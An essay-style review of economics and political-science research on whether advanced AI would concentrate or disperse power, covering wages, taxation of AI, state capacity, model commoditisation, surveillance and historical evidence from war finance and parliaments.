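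Wages might even survive nearly complete automation. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which the share of tasks that machines can do approaches 100%. Total labour income can persist if better tools or more physical capital raise the value of the remaining human work fast enough to make up for the shrinking number of tasks. Adding artificial workers raises human labour income if 1 − *α* − *ρ* is positive and lowers it if this is negative, where *α* is physical capital's share of income and *ρ* is higher when artificial workers are closer substitutes for people. If *α* is one third, adding artificial workers lowers human labour income when the elasticity of substitution between them and people is above 3, and raises it when the elasticity is below 3.

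Nobody has measured that elasticity for AI systems that can do almost every job, so these papers are not enough to predict what would happen to wages. But the argument about power doesn't depend on workers becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people remain prosperous but lose influence over what the economy does, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where they struggle to meet basic needs. They also include a simple model, inspired by work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete. If that model is right, rising wages in the early years would be weak evidence against the argument.

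### Whether the state or the owners gain

Even if the owners of AI received most of the income, a government might be able to take much of it. Drago and Laine expect states to tax AI companies more as the companies grow. These states would resemble oil states only if the companies could not leave. An oilfield cannot move, so a government can demand a larger share after the company has drilled. If the owners of AI can move their income elsewhere, the government has to please them, as a ruler has to please merchants with movable wealth.

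In the economy with 9,000 units of capital and 1,000 workers, a 30% tax on wages raises 300. If the capital consists of data centres that cannot move, and the government taxes their earnings at 80%, it collects another 7,200, and 96% of its revenue comes from owners who can do little about the tax. If the owners could instead move to a country that taxes earnings at 10%, and moving cost them another 5% of earnings, they would keep 85% abroad. The government could then tax them at no more than 15%, which would raise 1,350. It would still get 82% of its revenue from the owners, but they could threaten to leave.

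Power moves to the state in the first case, where the data centres are fixed, and to the owners in the second, where they can leave. Workers pay 300 in both. In the first case, a democratic government could afford to be very generous, and citizens would depend on keeping control of it. In the second, voters might control the government completely and still find that it has little to spend.

A data centre is hard to move once its owner has paid for the buildings and the grid connection. But its chips need replacing, and the owner can put the next ones in another country. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, find that an unexpected tax on existing capital would in theory be better than taxing its ordinary returns every year, but they reject it as impractical because investors would fear further expropriation. A government may therefore be able to tax data centres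 this way only once.

Profits from AI models can move between countries more easily than the machines that run them. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, note that multinational companies already transfer software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and record the profits there. A country could therefore host the machines and still receive little of the profit.

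Many countries host few advanced AI chips. Irwin and colleagues use the term "Compute South" for countries that have to rent these chips from a small group of richer ones. Governments in the Compute South cannot tax the data centres they rent from or, in most cases, the developers. Even if AI strengthened the American or Chinese state relative to its own companies, these governments could lose power relative to both that state and its companies.

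### Whether people would keep other kinds of leverage

Many people expect some jobs to remain human because customers will want them to. Drago and Laine reply that parents may well prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to fund schools. This assumes that governments pay for services mainly as an investment. But rich democracies spend large sums on pensions and health care for retired people because voters insist on it. Their argument is more convincing for autocracies. The number of people in the remaining jobs also matters. A few thousand irreplaceable engineers might have great influence, but this would help a dismissed accountant only if they used it on her behalf.

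Broad share ownership would change the result more directly. In the economy above, if everyone owned nine machines, each person would have ten times the income of a worker who owns none. Korinek and Lockwood discuss a version called Universal Basic Capital, in which everyone holds shares in AI companies, and recommend arranging it before labour loses its value. Kulveit and colleagues cite a counterargument by Beren Millidge: the English landed aristocracy owned most of the capital at the start of the industrial revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the wrong assets is dangerous when technology changes quickly, but it applies less to a fund that keeps buying shares in new companies.

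Share ownership may protect people's incomes better than their influence. A million people with one share each receive dividends but find it hard to act together, while a founder with a large block of votes can run the company. Small shareholders also depend on courts and a government to enforce their property rights.

The vote is the most important alternative source of leverage, because it does not depend on how much a person earns. A majority that controls the government could tax AI profits and distribute the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens who live on payments from the state no longer have economic influence over it, while the state gains economic influence over them. These citizens would need the state to remain responsive to them for other reasons.

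How long those reasons would last depends on how hard it is to take the vote away. Automated forces matter so much to the argument because they would remove one obstacle that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, soldiers who might disobey. But habits, courts and divisions within the elite would not disappear just because people stopped working. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Drago and Laine accept that established democracies have a better chance and recommend strengthening their institutions early. The vote could therefore remain effective for a long time in countries where several institutions protect it, although that protection would be weaker than it is today.

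Drago and Laine disagree with the view that access is irrelevant, because slow adoption would give people time to prepare. They favour AI that helps people work over AI that replaces them, and they want small firms to be able to adapt models to their own knowledge and keep control of their data. They also imagine AI agents that each act for one person and earn money for that person, so that the state still has human taxpayers. They see these measures as temporary, meant to let many people acquire skills, businesses and capital while their work still has value. Broad access could then lead to broad ownership, if people earn enough from AI to buy productive assets in time.

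The time available may be shorter than Drago and Laine thought. They wrote in April 2025 that, on trends measured by the research organisation METR, it would be almost seven years before AI systems could complete month-long software tasks with 80% reliability. In January 2026, METR reported that the length of tasks models could complete with 50% reliability had doubled about every three months since 2024. Companies and governments may still adopt AI much more slowly than its abilities improve, since they have to reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

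A reader on LessWrong raises a different doubt about the timing in *The Intelligence Curse*. The scenario seems to assume that AI stops improving when it can do every job but is not yet dangerous, and that a handful of owners then control systems of similar ability. The argument about incentives needs this stage to last years or decades. If it lasted only a few months, incentives to build schools or pay pensions would have little time to change, and other dangers would matter more.

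### Taxes that do not depend on wages

Some economists accept that AI may erode the taxes that governments now live on, and look for replacements. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise by taxing labour:

maximum labour tax revenue / national income = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to all capital, and *ε* measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If *ε* is 0.5 and capital receives one third of income, the maximum is 50% of national income. If capital receives nine tenths, the maximum falls to about 9.5%, even with wages taxed at 95%.

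Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes at that stage. At a constant rate, these taxes do not discourage saving, and neither does the tax on owners' spending in Przeworski and Wallerstein's model. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, though the paper's publisher says the company had no input into it.) But an owner who receives 901 and spends 50 pays tax on only the 50 and can reinvest the rest, so a consumption tax could pay for public services while ownership became steadily more concentrated.

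Their advice changes if AI systems come to use most of the economy's resources for purposes other than human consumption. A government would then have to tax the AI capital directly, a problem like deciding how many fish to take from a growing stock. In their simplest model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4%. Taxes on chips or robots make sense mainly at this later stage, because earlier they would discourage useful investment.

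They make an exception for rents, meaning profits above what was needed to attract the investment. In theory, a government can tax rents heavily without reducing investment, but it is hard to tell whether a company earned an enormous profit because it had a monopoly or because investors took a large risk that happened to succeed.

Governments could also own shares in AI companies through a public fund, and some proposals would have companies pay a tax in shares. Income from the shares would rise if AI transforms the economy and stay modest if it does not, so public ownership would work as a kind of insurance. It would also make the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates.

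Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and produces, and many developers charge by the token. A company would owe a percentage of its token sales, such as 10%, to the country where the customer uses the model. A country with no data centres could therefore collect the tax, and a developer could not avoid it by recording its profits elsewhere.

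The cloud company that runs the model would do much of the checking. It would first compare the developer's reported token count with its own records. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would inspect the system from the inside. This works less well when the developer and the cloud company are the same firm, as with Google, because the firm would be auditing itself. Irwin and colleagues would still impose the same duties on such a firm.

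Tokens are also an awkward unit to tax because the number of tokens in a sentence varies with the model and the language. The proposal therefore calls for separate rates for different families of models. Because the tax is a percentage of the price, revenue would depend on competition. If the price of tokens fell by 90% and people used five times as many, the government would collect half as much.

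The tax would apply only to final consumers, to avoid discouraging firms from investing. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay no token tax on the work the accountants used to do, so the government would have to recover the lost income tax another way, such as through a sales tax on the company's products. Irwin and colleagues also consider the objections that the tax could slow innovation and that countries with leading AI companies could block it.

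Models that people host themselves are an unsolved problem for a token tax. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer buys no tokens, so there is no sale to tax and no cloud company to count the tokens she uses. The more people gain access this way, the less a token tax would raise.

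## The argument that wide access weakens the state or the AI companies

Some people who expect broad access to spread power think governments would lose authority to citizens and firms with their own AI. Others think AI developers would lose their profits because customers could choose among many similar models. Either could happen without the other. For example, competition could ruin several developers but strengthen governments, which could buy cheap models from many suppliers.

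### Why governments might fall behind

Samuel Hammond argues in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation, that institutions depend on the costs of bargaining, finding information and monitoring people, and that AI could soon change these costs dramatically. For example, a factory's neighbours could in theory bargain with its owner over the smoke, but thousands of them would have to agree on a price and then check that he kept to it, so it is cheaper for a government to tax pollution. If AI lowered such costs, people might organise privately much of what now needs a government.

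Hammond's example in a later Foundation for American Innovation essay is the taxi. Cities used licences to control the quality of taxis, while ride-hailing apps used customer ratings and tracking. By Hammond's figures, taxis' share of trips in New York City fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. He expects something similar in courts, product safety and policing. In the taxi case, though, much of the authority that the public commission lost went to companies such as Uber, which set the rules for drivers and passengers.

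The outcome depends on who adopts AI first. The tax office in the earlier example has a budget of 1 million and receives 20,000 returns. Each inspection costs 1,000, so the office can inspect one return in twenty, and it makes evaders pay three times what they owed. The cost of an inspection falls to 100 if the office adopts AI, but rises to 10,000 if taxpayers use AI to complicate their affairs.

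| Who uses AI | Cost of an inspection | Returns inspected | Expected penalty for evading 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 5% | 15 |
| Only the tax office | 100 | 50% | 150 |
| Only taxpayers | 10,000 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Both | 1,000 | 5% | 15 |

If the state and private actors adopt AI at the same time, the balance of power between them doesn't change. The argument that broad access weakens the state therefore depends mostly on the state adopting AI later. A tax office recovers its position once it catches up, but a city may never regain the authority it lost to a ride-hailing company in the meantime.

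Hammond expects a delay in liberal democracies because AI spreads faster through private firms and constitutions restrict what officials may do with it. Even if AI could detect lies reliably, the Fifth Amendment would still protect American suspects from having to incriminate themselves. American law also bars employers from imposing lie detector tests, but Hammond thinks nobody could enforce this ban once AI could detect lies from a hidden recording of an employee's face. Governments can also be slow to act on AI's findings. In one tax department, inspectors confirmed that firms a model had identified as fraudulent did not exist, but the department had no clear process for following up.

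The history Hammond cites also gives a reason for doubt. He describes work by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso on the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. They used the gradual spread of railways and telegraph lines to show that the bureaucracy grew when politicians could monitor distant officials more easily. AI could also enlarge the state by making officials easier to monitor.

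Hammond's most dramatic forecasts, in which lawsuits overwhelm the courts and tax audits collapse, are for 2032 to 2035, so nobody can check them yet. He also assumes that the American government barely changes, and presents this as a warning.

### The contest between state and society

Hammond borrows the idea of a narrow corridor, the range in which state and society are strong enough to check each other. Acemoglu and Robinson (2022), in *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, model how countries enter or leave it. An elite that controls the state builds state capacity, *s*, while society builds its ability to act collectively, *x*. Both lie between 0 and 1 and wear out without further investment. When the two sides clash, the elite wins if

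*s* ≥ *x* + *σ*

Here *σ* is a random number, usually close to zero, that represents luck. The winner takes all of the country's income.

Extra capacity is worth most when the sides are evenly matched, because a small advantage is then most likely to decide the result. In a simplified version, the income is worth 100, and adding or replacing 0.1 of capacity costs 6. Luck ranges from −1 to 1, and its probability falls linearly on either side of zero.

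| Lead of the stronger side | Its chance of winning | Value to it of 0.1 more capacity | Value to the weaker side of 0.1 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | 87.5% | 4.5 | 5.5 |

When one side leads by 0.2 or less, adding 0.1 of capacity is worth more than 6 to both sides, so both keep building. When the lead is 0.5, both stop building and lose capacity until the weaker side has none. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that building from a low level costs extra, so the weaker side stays there. The stronger side then needs only enough capacity to remain ahead.

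The model therefore has three stable outcomes. In a despotic state the elite dominates, in a weak state society does, and in an inclusive state both have high capacity. The state has more capacity in the inclusive case than in the despotic one, because a strong society gives the elite a reason to keep investing. Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the outcomes with Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland. Three chosen cases can show that the mechanism is plausible, but not how often it operates.

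Suppose AI raises society's capacity by 0.3 in two countries. In the first, the state starts at 0.8 and society at 0.3, so the state's lead falls from 0.5 to 0.2. This moves the country into the corridor, and both sides start building capacity again. In the second, the state starts at 0.3 and society at 0.5, so society's lead rises from 0.2 to 0.5. This moves the country out of the corridor, and the state loses capacity. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise think war strengthens a state in the long run only under some balances of power.

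Two features of the model limit how far it applies to AI. It treats the people who control the state as a single elite, so it does not separately represent companies that might gain at the government's expense. Also, *x* measures people's ability to act together, which better personal assistants may not improve.

### Three ways AI could change a government from inside

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the corridor to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that matches highly skilled adults across a wide range of intellectual tasks. In their account, one side of the corridor is a "despotic Leviathan" (Thomas Hobbes's name for the sovereign state), which uses AI to monitor and control society. The other side is an "absent Leviathan", a state that has lost its legitimacy and ability to govern because AI spread faster outside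 the state than within it.

The argument covers three channels, starting with decisions that officials now make at their own discretion. Human drivers often roll slowly through a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police usually ignore it. Tesla's driving software learned the same habit, which led to a safety recall in 2022. If software detected every minor offence, laws that people tolerate because enforcement is lenient could become oppressive. But automated judgment could also be fairer. The American tax service audits many poor families partly because their returns are simple enough for its existing software, and a more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

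Automation could also change how agencies are organised. In what Bullock and colleagues call a system-level bureaucracy, software handles routine cases and few or no officials deal with the public. They worry that such an agency would leave decisions to very few people unless someone designed it otherwise.

The last channel is democratic feedback. A personal AI system that knew a citizen's views could respond to every public consultation and perhaps vote on their behalf. Governments would then hear from citizens far more often than they do through elections. But whoever chose the system's training data, or tampered with it, could distort what the government heard.

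The first two channels mainly strengthen whoever controls the government, and only democratic feedback clearly gives citizens more influence. Whether AI leads to an absent Leviathan therefore depends largely on what people do with it outside government. Bullock and colleagues expect a "legibility arms race", in which officials use AI to see what people are doing and people use it to hide, but they do not estimate who would win. They note that the US government's inventory of its AI uses, begun in 2023, came to list more than 1,000, mostly for handling data and supporting human decisions. None were AI agents doing varied and complex work on their own.

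Proposed remedies include technologies that answer a specific question about a dataset without revealing the rest. A tax office could learn whether someone owes money without reading all their bank records. This could give a state capacity without giving it as much control, but only if officials accepted the limits on what they could see.

### When customers can replace an AI developer

If several developers sell models of similar quality, competition pushes prices down towards the cost of running them, which economists call commoditisation. Open-weight models can lower prices further, because many cloud companies can run the same model and compete on price. A government could then refuse a developer's terms and buy elsewhere.

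*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that token prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models but showed almost no steady decline for the most advanced ones. The paper also reports that the market became less concentrated. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares, fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years. That is roughly the difference between a market with two equal firms, which would score 5,000, and one with five, which would score 2,000.

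Cheap rivals can give customers a better alternative to fall back on, even if they never use it. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites industry reports that the open-weight models of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, have anchored prices in China since early 2025, even for customers who stayed with other suppliers.

The same source estimates that a firm can host an open-weight model on rented machines for about $15,000 a month. If an agency would also have to spend $360,000 to switch to that model, or $10,000 a month over three years, its present supplier can charge up to $25,000 a month before the agency gains by leaving. If the supplier's model makes fewer mistakes, and that is worth $20,000 a month to the agency, the limit rises to $45,000. The free alternative therefore limits the supplier's price but may still leave it a large profit.

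Customers do seem willing to pay such premiums. *State of AI* (2026) examined 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many developers. Despite drastic differences in price, customers used cheap open models for large volumes of less valuable work but kept paying OpenAI and Anthropic for more valuable tasks. Switching models is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so a ministry would probably be even slower to switch.

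*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion but also reports that some American firms have moved work to Chinese models to save money. It finds that downloadable models still poorly serve customers who need a supplier they can hold accountable. Governments often need such a supplier. Western governments have debated restricting Chinese models on security and other grounds. A government that restricted them might avoid depending on Chinese models but would weaken its fallback in negotiations with American developers.

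### Where the developers' profits would go

Who gains from falling model prices depends on how competitive the rest of the industry is. For example, a firm might value a job that AI can do at 100. If electricity, wear on machines and other unavoidable costs come to 10, that leaves 90 to divide. The table is based on the assumptions that a developer without rivals can charge 90 and that scarce compute would cost 60 instead of 10.

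| Market | Developer | Owners of compute and chip makers | Firm using AI | Its customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, plentiful compute | 80 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Many developers, plentiful compute, one firm using AI | 0 | 0 | 90 | 0 |
| Many developers, plentiful compute, many competing firms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Many developers, scarce compute, many competing firms | 0 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

In the last row, how chip makers and cloud companies divide the 50 depends on which is harder to replace. If many cloud companies had to buy from one chip maker, that chip maker could raise its price and take most of the gain. Demand for compute did not fall after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and people used more of both open and closed models. That is consistent with cheaper models increasing total use, though it does not show how the profits were divided.

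Consumers would get most of the gain only if the markets for both compute and goods made with AI were competitive. Even then, firms could replace workers, so labour's share of income could fall without developers making a profit.

The consequences for governments depend on where AI developers are based. A country without any would benefit from commoditisation, because money that had gone to a foreign developer would stay with its own firms and consumers. The developer's home government would lose taxable profit. If compute were scarce, a country that rented it from abroad might only exchange dependence on a foreign developer for dependence on a foreign cloud company.

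Commoditisation may also limit itself. Training a new version of one of the best models costs billions of dollars, according to *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. If competition pushes prices down to the cost of running the models, developers can't recover that money from sales. Some would leave the market, and the others could then raise prices. Competition could last longer if governments paid for training, or if cloud companies did so to sell more compute, but these sponsors would then influence which models exist.

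### Whether diffusion would lead to mass surveillance

Broad access may also lead people to demand more government control. In another Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up their privacy, line their homes with lead, or ask the government to inspect everyone's glasses. He fears that if AI improves attacks faster than defences, people will choose the equivalent of those inspections. Rapid open release would then help create the powerful state that many of its supporters fear most.

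A few dangerous people could be enough to bring about lasting security measures. The United States introduced such measures after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and kept them after the fear of terrorism had faded. Hammond thinks the country overreacted, and cites an estimate that the switch from flying to driving led to about 1,600 additional traffic deaths in the following year.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's more general "vulnerable world hypothesis" is, roughly, that at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be devastated unless preventive policing and global governance become far better. If one AI user in ten million would attempt a mass attack in a given year, a million users would mean about a 10% chance of at least one attempt that year, and 100 million users would mean an average of ten attempts. Better defences could help as much as fewer users, since stopping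 99% of those ten attempts would bring the chance of a successful attack back to about 10%. The hypothesis matters most if no defence can be that reliable.

Even AI that is not a weapon can be dangerous. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if many groups could use AI to build better AI, more of them could lose control of it, and they would all find it harder to agree on a pause.

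Governments may increase surveillance whether or not access is broad. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) notes that AI sharply reduces the cost and labour of monitoring a population, and that the trade in surveillance technology extends beyond authoritarian states. If governments would use this technology anyway, restricting access would deprive citizens of AI without preventing surveillance. Anyone arguing that broad access causes surveillance therefore needs evidence that governments would otherwise hold back. Surveillance could also protect people against a seizure of power by exposing a coup plot, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out, but only if the plotters do not control the surveillance.

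The form of surveillance would depend on the hardware a dangerous model needs. Inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings if it needs a large data centre, but they might have to watch homes if it runs on a home computer.

### Control by a few, or by nobody

*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* takes the surveillance argument further. It concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning future AI that could improve itself, invent weapons or take over. The essay argues that if many people had such systems, only extremely detailed surveillance could prevent disaster, and whoever ran that surveillance would have the ultimate power that broad access was supposed to prevent. It concludes that letting one person or a small group control the most advanced AI from the start might therefore be safer. The essay favors a slowdown, however, and says that sharing today's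 open-weight models probably makes the world safer.

This proposal depends on a ruler who would treat people well without needing them. The author expects secure power to improve most people's character, because rulers have mostly done harm out of greed, fear or ignorance, and a superintelligent adviser would remove these causes. The author puts the chance of a good outcome at 90–99%, but this is a guess about a situation that has never existed. The essay's account of Russian serfdom, its main historical example, is based entirely on answers from AI models.

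A critical reader replies that people who harm others for a small profit are dangerous even if they are not sadists. The author answers that a ruler who controlled a superintelligence could have unlimited wealth without harming anyone, and that most people feel more empathy than cruelty. That answer is reasonable for greed, but rulers can also want obedience, admiration or a society that follows their religion, and wealth does not satisfy those wishes. The author also believes that competition for power selects worse people and makes them worse still. The person who won control of a superintelligence would probably have come through the fiercest competition in history, and if the author were too optimistic about their character, nobody could remove them.

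In *All Watched Over*, Boaz Barak argues that nobody should have a monopoly on intelligence, not even a well-behaved AI system. He wrote it after a discussion with Sam Altman but says the views are his own. Barak accepts that the dangers are real, as Soviet spies were in the McCarthy era and terrorists were when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. He thinks neither threat justified the loss of liberty. He also doubts that centralised means would lead to a decentralised future, since violent revolutions often produce authoritarian governments.

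His examples show how easily a government can exaggerate a threat, but in both cases the country could survive the government's mistakes. They are less relevant to a weapon that could kill millions in one attack. He wants developers to design AI from the beginning to distribute power, but he doesn't explain how they could do this while larger systems keep outperforming smaller ones.

In his case for open research, Andy Konwinski proposes a shared institution, funded by public and philanthropic money, with its own compute and access to the best models. He argues that safety depends on finding and correcting mistakes, which outside researchers can do only if they can examine the systems. This would guard against misuse better than releasing every model, because an institution can check who works there. But its funders and managers would decide whom to admit, so it would widen access for researchers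 more than for the public. Konwinski concedes that it could not match the largest companies' budgets.

He cites the internet as a case where openness in one part of an industry did not prevent concentration in another. Its open protocols let people build businesses without anyone's permission, and some of those businesses became the cloud companies that now own most of the world's AI compute.

### Conditions for each claim

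Broad access would weaken a state if private groups adopted AI sooner than officials, kept that lead for years, and used it to avoid taxes and rules or to provide services people now expect from government. Whether citizens gained would depend on who took over those services, since they would have more influence over a cooperative they ran than over a company that could exclude them. A government that adopted AI quickly could become stronger even if every citizen had the same models, especially if it no longer needed many officials.

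AI developers would lose bargaining power if several suppliers stayed close to the best model on the tasks customers value most and switching cost customers less than it saved them. This depends partly on the gap between open and closed models, and partly on how long a government needs to move its records and retrain its staff. Owners of capital would lose power as a group only if compute were also plentiful and the firms that use AI competed with each other.

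Wide access to advanced AI would probably lead to mass surveillance if small groups could do enormous harm with equipment that inspectors could not easily find, defences could not keep up, and courts and legislatures allowed the surveillance or could not stop it. If the most dangerous systems still needed large data centres, a government could inspect those and leave ordinary users alone.

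## What the history of war finance, mass armies and trading companies shows

If rulers share power with the people they need, a change in what they need should change who has influence. War is a good test of this because military technology changed several times over the last six centuries, and each change affected how much money or how many soldiers rulers needed.

### When money began to win wars

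European rulers fought almost constantly long before they built strong states. Great powers were at war with each other in 95% of the years from 1500 to 1700, and medieval Europe and early China had frequent wars too. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that war only began to build states when it became expensive. Walls that had survived year-long sieges could fall to cannon within hours. Italian engineers responded with earthen ramparts faced with brick, which withstood cannon fire but cost immense sums, and rulers began to train soldiers all year round. Armed forces regularly took 80% or more of government spending.

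In their model, two rulers each decide how far to centralise tax collection, which means fighting or buying off the nobles who control it locally. If the rulers go to war, the winner takes the loser's revenue. When the sides are equal in other respects, the first ruler's chance of winning is

*p* = *R*₁^*λ* / (*R*₁^*λ* + *R*₂^*λ*)

Here *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the two revenues, and *λ* measures how much money matters in war. Suppose the revenues are 100 and 20, war is certain and it destroys nothing.

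| *λ* | Richer ruler's chance of winning | Value to the richer ruler of 10 more revenue | Value to the poorer ruler of 10 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 83% | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 99% | 10.2 | 2.5 |

If a ruler must pay the nobles 6 to collect another 10, neither ruler centralises when *λ* is 0, because on average half of the extra revenue would go to the enemy. Both centralise when *λ* is 1. When *λ* is 3, only the richer ruler does, because the poorer one would almost certainly lose anyway.

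Gennaioli and Voth compared these predictions with records of 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. Before 1650, the richer side won less than half the time. After 1650, it won more often than it lost, especially when its revenue advantage was larger. Taxes per person in England rose from 1.5 to 15.5 times an urban worker's daily wage, while in the Ottoman Empire they fell from 1.7 to 1.5. States that had absorbed many smaller ones, covered a large area or had a diverse population were more likely to fall behind. After 1650, taxes relative to wages fell from one half-century to the next in a third of cases among these divided states, compared with an eighth among more cohesive ones.

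The evidence on battles is thinner than the total suggests. The main regressions use 257 battles, only 38 of which took place before 1650. The estimated effect of money is about 40% larger after 1650, but 38 battles are too few to show reliably that the effect changed. Gennaioli and Voth say they are checking whether the patterns fit their theory, not identifying a cause.

### Towns that collected their own taxes

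A ruler's need for money gives influence only to people who can withhold some. Angelucci, Meraglia and Voigtländer studied which English towns could do this in *How Merchant Towns Shaped Parliaments* (2022). Sheriffs, who had bought the right to collect taxes in a county, had little interest in providing the courts and officials that trade required. From the twelfth century, many trading towns therefore agreed to pay the king more each year in return for a Farm Grant, the right to collect their own taxes and run their own courts.

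When the king later needed extra taxes for a war, he had to ask Parliament, and he called on some towns to send members. In the working-paper version, Angelucci and colleagues (2017) count 554 towns in 1348, of which 90 had Farm Grants. Of those 90, 64 had seats in Parliament (71%), compared with 66 of the other 464 (14%). Of the 64 towns with both, 58 received the grant before the seat.

Rich towns might have obtained both the grant and the seat because they were rich. To test this, Angelucci and colleagues compared the king's towns with towns that belonged to local lords, which almost never received Farm Grants. Among the king's towns, those on the coast, a navigable river or a Roman road were more likely to have seats. Among the lords' towns, location made no clear difference, which suggests that trade led to a seat mainly through self-government. The result held even when they compared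 the poorer half of the king's towns with the richer half of the lords' towns. However, the king did not assign grants at random, and the comparison fails if the two groups of towns differed in ways the records don't show.

This result supports Bates and Lien's idea that taxpayers who can hold back revenue get a say, but it suggests that movable wealth alone was not enough. Merchants in a lord's town could also move or hide their wealth, yet a good location for trade did not make their town clearly more likely to have a seat. The self-governing towns had their own officials, whose cooperation the king needed to collect taxes there.

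The effects also lasted. Towns with Farm Grants were more likely to raise volunteers for Parliament against the king in 1642, and their MPs were more likely to vote for the Great Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise. But only a fairly small group of people gained influence. *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence* notes that sceptics of the benefits of town government consider both town councils and parliaments prone to capture by special interests.

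Cox, Dincecco and Onorato (2024) found in *Window of Opportunity* that medieval monarchs outside England established parliaments only after they had encouraged self-governing towns. War made a new parliament more likely only where such towns already existed.

### Kings who got rid of the veto

A king who needs a parliament's money also has a reason to abolish its power to refuse. *Warfare, Fiscal Gridlock, and State Formation during Europe's Military Revolution* (Cox, Dincecco and Onorato, 2025) examines how often this happened. In medieval Europe, parliaments decided whether to grant war taxes, but monarchs decided how to spend them and nobody could audit the spending, so parliaments were reluctant to pay. This deadlock became more dangerous as wars became more expensive. The two ways out were for the king to take over taxation or for parliament to take over spending.

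Cox and colleagues followed 101 territories in nine monarchies from 1500 to 1800. They recorded 193 major reforms that tried to weaken parliaments' control of taxes and 76 that tried to weaken monarchs' control of spending. By 1789, monarchs had taken over taxation in more than half of the territories, and parliaments had taken over spending in 10%. If a territory's monarch had fought throughout the previous decade, its parliament was 3.6 percentage points more likely to lose authority over taxes in any given year.

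Cox and colleagues argue that kings won more often because a king could act alone and divide his opponents, whereas the defenders of a parliament had to act together. All but one of the absolutist monarchies did concede control of part of the spending to regional parliaments or towns. Even so, the kings' victories are a serious problem for any theory in which a ruler's need for a group reliably increases that group's influence, because the same need can lead him to break the group's power if it is badly organised.

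In 1688, the Dutch prince William of Orange replaced James II with the support of much of the English elite. *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989), by Douglass North and Barry Weingast, argues that the change made the government's promises to lenders believable. Earlier kings had forced people to lend and repaid them late or not at all, and in 1672 Charles II suspended payments to his bankers. After 1688, Parliament controlled taxes and supervised spending, and a king who wanted to default would have had to overcome its opposition.

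A lender who can earn 3% safely elsewhere but sees a one in ten chance of losing everything will ask the king for about 14%. If the danger disappears, 3% is enough. According to North and Weingast, government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697, and the interest rate on it fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

Critics have disputed both the timing and the cause. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh found that the cost of British government borrowing stayed high and volatile for decades after 1688 and moved with wars. Gregory Clark examined returns on land and other private investments and found no sudden change in 1688, which is hard to explain if property had suddenly become much safer. David Stasavage argued that borrowing became cheaper when the Whigs, a party with many government creditors among its supporters, dominated Parliament.

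Stasavage's version seems most convincing, because a parliament hostile to lenders could have defaulted just as a king could. It also means the promise protected people well represented in Parliament, at a time when only a small minority of men could vote. *War and the Rise of Parliaments* (2022) suggests that such a change may be possible only under rare conditions. In its model, a monarch hands power to parliament only while facing a threat to his survival, and only if both his military strength and his agreement with commercial elites are moderate.

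### What made mass armies possible and what ended them

Many historians date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government called on the whole nation to fight. Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested this claim in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), using data on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found little evidence that the Revolution was a turning point, and attributed the largest armies to the railway.

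Before railways, an army could not bring enough food to a battlefield, so it lived off the surrounding land. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly to avoid starving. An army of several million would have run out of food almost at once. Railways could carry men, munitions and food, and the telegraph let generals command forces of that size. Armies of 10% of a country's population became feasible, and governments could raise them only by recruiting from most of society.

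In the working-paper version of their study, Onorato and colleagues (2012) looked for shifts in army size at three dates. They found no significant rise from 1789, a large rise from 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, and a fall from 1970, around the time cruise missiles became practical. Countries with more kilometres of railway also mobilised a larger share of their people, while countries with cruise missiles mobilised a smaller share. But armies were already growing before railways. Rouanet and Piano, citing the published study, report that the average army of western Europe's great powers doubled between the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries.

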